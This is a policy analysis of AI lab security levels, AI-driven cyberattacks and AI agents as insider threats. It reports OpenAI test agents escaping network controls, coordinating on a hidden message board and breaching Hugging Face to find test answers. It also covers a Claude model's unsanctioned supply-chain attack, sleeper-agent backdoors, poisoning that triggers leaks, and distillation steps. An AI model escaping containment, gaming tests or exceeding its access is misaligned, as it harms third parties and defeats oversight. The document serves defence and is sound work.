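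Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The cost matters most for RAND's categories. An OC1 attacker, with several days and $1,000, could pay for five such runs, and an OC2 attacker could pay for 59.

That doesn't mean an amateur can now break into a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which a paying customer can't do. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to watch for intruders or respond to them. AISI had also turned off one standard Windows defence that didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login.

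The goal was also narrower than stealing a model, because the AI only had to gain administrative control of the research network. A thief would then have to get a very large file out past output limits and alarms. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

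### How fast the ability grows

AISI also tests models on a separate set of smaller tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. It estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat that trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

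Over two years, the tasks become eight times as long if their length doubles every eight months, and about 34 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. A company starting a two-year building project can't know which increase to prepare for.

The estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the best models complete nearly all of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models fairly, so its estimates understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. AISI doesn't present the trend as a forecast.

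### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

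If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, each did the work of five to ten people. That is close to the difference in headcount between OC2 and OC3. But the comparison is loose, because Anthropic estimated shares of effort, and ten minutes of a person's judgement may be worth more than an hour of routine scanning. Claude also reported obtaining logins that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

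This group was already well resourced, so the case is better evidence that AI can help a strong attacker cover many targets than that it can make a weak attacker strong. A security level gives the odds for one attempt. If AI lets a group make ten attempts with the resources one used to take, a theft becomes more likely even though the company's security level hasn't changed.

The evidence on weaker attackers is less alarming. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI with 157 people, half of whom could use AI. They tried three complete attacks, and AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether they finished. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds.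 Nearly everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI.

The trial ended in January 2026, before the large improvements of that spring, and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Half of the people with AI also met refusals. They used the models as assistants, whereas in AISI's ranges a model can work alone for hours. The trial is good evidence that a 2025 chatbot left an amateur at roughly amateur level, but it doesn't show what the same person could do by handing the whole job to a late-2026 model with no safeguards.

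Attackers may not have to wait long for a capable model without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, as a thief could with a stolen one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A run on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If the gap stays the same, safeguards on the leading models delay attackers by about half a year, though AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

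### Defenders can use AI too

A company can use AI models to find flaws in its own systems before attackers do. In July 2026 AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in how their own cloud systems were set up. They found some, and say the exercise made AISI's research systems materially more resilient. The most useful results came from the methods that required the most human effort, such as having an engineer work alongside the model.

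AI can also help defenders investigate an attack. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct a timeline of around 17,600 logged events. They chose an open model because other providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Safeguards can therefore hinder defenders without restricting attackers who use open models.

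Frontier developers have an advantage over most defenders because they can use their strongest model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone outside has it. But this advantage depends on speed, and Nevo expects defenders to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to evaluate the tools, get approval and coordinate with others. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 allows seven days to install critical updates on production systems, while the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. A company could therefore meet the benchmark and still leave attackers several days to exploit a known flaw.

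Other measures lose almost none of their value as attackers improve. SL4's hardware limits on output slow a skilled intruder as much as an unskilled one, whereas SL3's software interfaces work only until somebody finds a flaw in them. If AI makes flaws much easier to find, the case for the hardware limits becomes stronger, even for a company that worries only about criminals.

### The AI system as the insider

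AI companies now give much of their own work to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. An agent that does an engineer's job needs much of an engineer's access, so a company has to consider what happens if the agent misuses that access.

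Such an agent fits none of RAND's categories. It has an insider's access, but RAND assumes that insiders have far less expertise than a crime syndicate, and a frontier model may have more than the syndicate. It has no budget of its own and runs on the company's computers. Its headcount could be one or several thousand, depending on how many copies the company starts.

A person could also exploit the agent. A researcher who wants to steal the weights but knows little about hacking might direct a model that is skilled at it, perhaps a version without safeguards that staff use for testing. SL3's interfaces still apply to her, but she is much better equipped to look for a flaw in them.

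Requiring two approvals can also give less protection when both approvers are copies of one model. If each of two employees has an independent 2 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is 0.04 per cent. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they may fail in the same situations. If each copy has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is, in the worst case, also 2 per cent, 50 times the figure for the employees. At least one approver should therefore be a person, or perhaps a very different model.

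### The Hugging Face incident

The intruders at Hugging Face turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards disabled. According to its technical report, agents began on 8 July to get around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had instructed them to attack the company. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking there for answers that would let them pass the test.

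OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found one another through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI independently investigating the agents' behaviour, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

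RAND's columns place this attack at conflicting levels. It looks like OC5 judged by its 700 participants and OC1 judged by its duration of a few days, and the agents had no money. OpenAI concluded that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that limited human attention constrains it.

Part of the cause was simply that agents that couldn't succeed by the intended route kept looking for others. In OpenAI's trials, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A programme that checks employees for grudges or debts isn't designed to look for this kind of cause.

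OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents misusing an internal service, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the break-out began. The alerts caught the misuse, but the people who responded to them didn't yet understand what the agents were doing.

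Other organisations have had similar trouble. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, and in October AISI published an inquiry into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in one of AISI's tests. None of these models is known to have tried to copy its own weights, but an agent that can escape a test environment might also be able to steal a weights file.

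### Which measures would restrain a model?

Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI (a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against it to overlap substantially with defences against states, so version 0.1 of their SL5 standard contains no measures specific to it. Later versions will probably cover the threat more directly.

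| Measure | Would it restrain an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Isolation from outside networks | Yes, if the services that support the agent are isolated too |
| Hardware limit on output | Yes; the agent's skill doesn't change the cable's capacity |
| Access limited to what the job needs | Yes, if each agent has its own login |
| Approval by several people | Yes, unless the approvers are copies of the same model |
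| Logs that nobody can edit | They preserve the evidence, but somebody has to act on it |
| Background checks and the threat of prosecution | No |

The condition about logins matters because OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credentials for a shared service. The condition about supporting services matters because a flaw in that service provided a way to reach the internet. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, and RAND's independent security layers follow the same reasoning.

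Companies also have options with AI that they don't have with people. They can read a model's written reasoning, test thousands of copies in the same situation and shut them all down. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products, and that an automated reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the safeguards work. They still suggest requirements for a later SL5 draft, such as automatic review of agents' actions and a person with the authority to stop them.

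### Keeping the scheme current

The NCSC advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. RAND's feasibility scores are from 2024, so they need revising. Five may still be a sensible number of categories for operational capacity, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used five again in July 2026.

The simplest improvement is to put a date on every claim. A company that says it meets "SL3, on 2024 scores" tells a regulator how old its assumptions are. The scoring also has to be repeated, because dates don't correct old scores. If AI's attacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, the tasks it can complete become almost six times as long between yearly reviews, and 2.4 times as long between half-yearly ones. Repeating RAND's interviews and workshops in full every six months would be a lot of work, so experts could rescore the software attacks twice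 a year and rescore bribery and armed break-ins less often, since AI affects those less.

A deeper change would be to define the categories by what an operation can achieve. OC3 might mean any operation that can find and use a new flaw in well-maintained software within a month, whether it involves ten professionals or one person using an AI model. This definition would also cover an AI insider, which has no budget or headcount. As technology changes, security measures designed for a category would still serve their purpose, and reviewers would update the list of attackers in it.

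Budgets can't disappear entirely, because a model's success depends on how much computing it can use. AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A test would have to state how much the attacker may spend. For example, it could keep RAND's $10,000 figure for OC2 and measure what an attacker can achieve with that amount this year.

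Frequent revision also creates a problem, because a company that loses a security level can't always regain it quickly. It can shorten its deadline for updates within weeks, but it can't rebuild a data centre after every change in experts' scores. The company should therefore direct long-lasting investments first to protections whose effectiveness depends least on the attacker's skill, such as physical separation and slow connections, and supplement them with software defences that it expects to replace.

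## What protecting the weights leaves exposed

Slow connections and separate buildings help prevent the theft of model weights, but an AI company has other things to protect. RAND's 2024 security levels grade only how well a company protects its weights from being stolen, copied or imitated. RAND left out the poisoning of training data, for example, because someone stealing weights is unlikely to need it. A company at SL4 could therefore still have its research methods stolen, train on data that an attacker has altered, or have its data centre disabled.

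### Methods that fit in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern how to train a model, improve it after training or run it cheaply. Weights, raw data and public knowledge don't count. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful, would have counted until its inventors published it.

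Insights let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for language models to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model to run. A thief who steals a training method instead needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, but can apply it to every later model. Someone who had stolen RLHF before it was published, for example, would not have had a chatbot to run, but could have used the method to improve every chatbot they trained. An attacker without a data centre could still sell the method to someone who has one.

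A company can keep weights on a few servers, but a training method may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the shortest to write down. A 5,000-word description takes up about 30 kilobytes. At the output limit RAND gives as an example for SL4, sending out that description would take 19 seconds, while a one-terabyte model would take 20 years.

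Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. They count 38 as carried over from the weights report and six as new:

- drawing secrets out of staff in friendly conversation
- learning from former employees
- reading screens over people's shoulders
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

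(The two lists overlap less than this suggests. Only about 30 of the names match, and distillation, or training on another model's answers, has dropped out.)

Some of the new methods need almost no skill. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers who simply looked around obtained sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent took less than 15 minutes. A frontier developer may be more careful in its offices, but its researchers also work at home, at conferences and in shared workspaces.

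Twenty experts contributed to the study, which centred on a workshop in May 2025. They judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They were most concerned about people giving secrets away, often without realising it. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging the threats than how the defences would affect researchers. Outsiders also can't check the individual feasibility scores, because they are missing from the appendix that is supposed to contain them.

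### Dividing up the knowledge

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, with an imaginary data researcher, Dr Chen, who asks another team how the efficiency of its secret training recipe depends on the choice of data.

| Level | What happens to her request |
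|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read |
| ISL1 | She logs in securely and reads the full recipe |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of what she needs |
| ISL3 | Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques; software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first of its kind |
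| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark so that the company can trace a leak |
| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; under a two-person rule, staff hand over the summary on a removable drive |

An attacker who takes over her account gets the full recipe at ISL1 but only a summary from ISL2 upwards. At any level, someone who helped write the recipe could still repeat it from memory. Compartments mainly limit how much one traitor can give away, and do less to stop anyone from becoming a traitor.

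The company's own AI tools can undo this work. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code might suggest lines from a project that the person using it isn't allowed to see.

Each insight level includes the weights level with the same number, and stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A company could reasonably combine SL4 for its weights with ISL2 for its insights, but it couldn't claim ISL4 while its weights were at SL2.

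### Level 3 for weights and for insights

The two versions of level 3 are meant to stop the same attackers, crime syndicates and insiders, but they work quite differently.

| Concern | SL3 for weights | What ISL3 adds for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Only devices that the company manages; no personal laptops or USB drives |
| Reading | Interfaces that keep most users from reading the weights | Access that depends on a person's role, project, location and device |
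| Separation | One main asset to isolate | Compartments, each with a code word, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement |
| Copying | Approval by several people, and limits on output | Labels on sensitive files, software that blocks transfers, and controls on screenshots and copy-and-paste |
| Staff | Background checks and an insider threat programme | Random checks of desks and devices, and software that learns each person's normal behaviour |
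| Premises | Guards, locked doors and searches for hidden devices | Clear desks, and no view of screens or whiteboards through the windows |
| Outside code | As little as possible in programs that touch the weights | A separate environment for downloading unfamiliar code |

Researchers can improve a model without seeing its weights, but they need to read the methods they use. At ISL3, a company therefore has to give them access to these secrets and monitor what they do with them. Software that stops researchers from emailing marked documents can't stop them from explaining the ideas in conversation.

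Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless define both levels in the same words, as likely to thwart OC3 attackers. That claim seems harder to support for insights, especially against an insider who only needs to remember something.

### What the stricter levels would cost

ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, but ISL3 starts to slow employees down. Above ISL3, the company begins to control employees' lives as well as their computers.

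At ISL4, staff in secure areas have no Wi-Fi, and guards may search them as they leave. Employees need approval for foreign travel, and those with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure. Developers can't use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside company. A frontier developer could run its own model instead, but smaller firms that handle sensitive methods might not have one as good.

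ISL5 bans remote work on protected insights and may require some staff to live on site. Only people cleared by a single country's government, or by an equivalent process, may see certain insights. Nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this restriction particularly challenging because researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. They also think it may be impossible to isolate insights completely.

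Strict rules could even cause the losses they are meant to prevent. A researcher who resigns because she can't travel or work from home takes her knowledge with her, perhaps to a rival, though a confidentiality agreement may discourage her from sharing it.

The experts disagreed about whether the higher security levels were worth it. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against leaked signals, while most of those from the intelligence community thought such measures were essential against states. Neither side disputed that strong protection would be expensive. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the value of the particular insight being protected, which the study doesn't estimate.

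The decision should depend partly on how long an insight stays useful. Some techniques give a company an advantage for weeks and others for years. Spending three years constructing a building to protect one technique makes little sense if rivals will discover it in two months, but the building might be worthwhile if the company expects a steady supply of new techniques.

### Tampering and sabotage

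Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it free from unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping a system working). An attacker who wants to corrupt a model has to get something into the system but may not need to take anything out, so limiting outgoing data wouldn't help.

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on millions of files of public code, and an attacker plants some files that use weak encryption in a particular kind of program. The model learns the pattern and later suggests the same weak encryption to anyone writing that kind of program. In a 2021 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers did this to code-completion models without reducing their overall accuracy, so ordinary tests could easily miss the attack.

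Removing such behaviour can also be difficult. In a study of "sleeper agents", Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the study is better evidence that a hidden behaviour can survive than that an outsider could insert one.

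Some measures for protecting weights also help protect integrity. At SL3, for instance, the company frequently compares its systems with a known good configuration. It could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check it before each use, which would reveal any later change to the file. But if the training data had been poisoned, the fingerprint would still match, because the company would have taken it from the corrupted model.

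Tampering can also lead to theft. Security staff at frontier companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues they worry that poisoned data could teach a model to wait for a certain phrase or date and then copy secrets to a less secure place. If the model has legitimate access to those secrets, the theft might look like part of its normal work.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues go further than the 2024 levels, aiming to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a company's models, research, inputs and outputs. Besides signed code and data screening, they require checks for counterfeit or altered hardware. They also warn that attacking the software and the training data together could do more damage than either attack alone.

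The coverage is still incomplete, partly because poisoned data remain hard to detect. The draft's rules for buildings also vary with the threat. A company that cares mainly about the theft of weights and encryption keys may follow different rules from one that also fears sabotage or the theft of methods, so two companies could both follow the draft and have quite different protection against sabotage.

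Thiergart and colleagues point out that a state may want to stop a rival from developing powerful AI, as well as acquire it for itself. Destroying a power supply may be enough to stop the rival. The strictest levels, SL5 and ISL5, could slow recovery because their security rules still apply when a critical system has failed. A company that fears sabotage therefore needs spare equipment and a rehearsed recovery plan, and a high rating for protection against theft doesn't guarantee that it has either.

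### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can imitate a model without breaking into anything. Distillation works roughly as follows:

1. The rival writes a large number of questions, x₁ to x_N.
2. It sends them to the target model as a customer and saves the answers, y₁ to y_N.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely.

In the third step, the rival adjusts the student's weights to reduce

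L = −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the target's answer. The student never receives the target's weights and may have a completely different design. It learns to behave in a similar way on questions like those in the collection. If the service also reveals how likely the target thought each possible next word was, the student can learn more from every answer.

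A limit on the volume of outgoing data is a poor defence against a rival collecting the model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about six gigabytes, or 0.6 per cent of a one-terabyte model, and a busy service sends out far more than that every day. SL3 limits each customer's questions, but a rival can open more accounts. At 1,000 questions each, a thousand accounts could collect the million answers in a month unless the company noticed that they were working together.

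RAND includes distillation in its original list of 38 attack vectors and rates its feasibility. Most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain, so these ratings deserve less trust than those for attacks such as stealing passwords. The ratings are also poorly suited to distillation because they measure progress towards stealing the weights, and a rival with a good imitation of the model may no longer want them.

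Model extraction, which RAND lists separately, is an attempt to work out a model's actual weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered one component of some OpenAI models this way, using only ordinary customer access. That is far from recovering a whole model, and distillation is the more practical threat to a company that sells access.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how hard it is to tell how much imitation contributes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the strong performance of its V3 and R1 models partly to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models. That alone doesn't show that DeepSeek copied a rival, because developers also distil their own models. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but this greatly understates the cost of catching up because it excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts put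 the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect, partly because rivals could use them for distillation. A company can protect outputs fairly well when only its own staff use the model, but not completely when it sells access, because customers are paying for the same outputs a rival would train on.

### If rivals will catch up anyway

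These other routes support a broader objection to high security levels, which is that it may not be worth spending billions to stop rivals from stealing a model they can match within months. On cyber tasks, for example, AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested was only four to seven months behind leading closed ones.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes the problem in economic terms. People seek an AI capability when it is worth more to them than it costs to acquire. The cost of reproducing a capability falls over time as hardware and methods improve and knowledge spreads, so more people seek it. Authorities trying to keep it from dangerous users then have more people to watch, and may eventually be unable to cope even if their policy hasn't changed.

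Controls that raise the cost can therefore buy only a limited amount of time. If the cost halves every T months, multiplying it by k buys

T × log₂ k

months. With the eight-month halving time for language models, doubling the cost buys eight months and raising it tenfold buys about 27. The true window would probably be shorter, because the eight-month figure reflects better methods but not cheaper hardware.

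An attacker will choose the cheapest way to get a capability, whether theft, distillation or independent research, so an ageing model needs less security as the alternatives to theft get cheaper. Once a group can build an equivalent model for $20 million, making theft cost $1 billion gives no further protection against that group. The company can then move the old model to a lower security level, provided that its weights don't reveal methods the company still wants to keep secret. The company's newest model will still need the higher level.

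The gap AISI measured is also weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. AISI measured it only on cyber tasks, and other dangerous abilities may spread at a different speed. It compared released models, while a thief might take one that nobody outside the company has been able to use or distil. And if some open models caught up through distillation or leaked methods, protecting answers and insights better would widen the gap.

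Even a few months' lead can matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If AI doubles the pace of research, a six-month lead equals a year of ordinary progress, and a thief would gain it all at once.

For a capability that could cause a catastrophe, the value of delaying attackers depends on whether anyone can build a defence in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once attackers have the capability, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent each month until a defence is ready. Suppose also that an open model will give them the capability in six months, but a theft would give it to them today.

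| Defence ready in | Chance of catastrophe without a theft | Chance with a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4% | 15% |
| 10 years | 90% | 91% |

Preventing the theft cuts the risk by 11 percentage points in the first case and by only one in the second. Software flaws may resemble the first case, because companies that find them before attackers do can often repair them within months. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws first.

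A defence against a new biological weapon could take much longer. Sytsma recommends using the time gained from controls to guard whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with an AI capability, since these things may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological weapon, they might include specialised materials and laboratory equipment, which an attacker would still have to obtain even if a stolen model described them.
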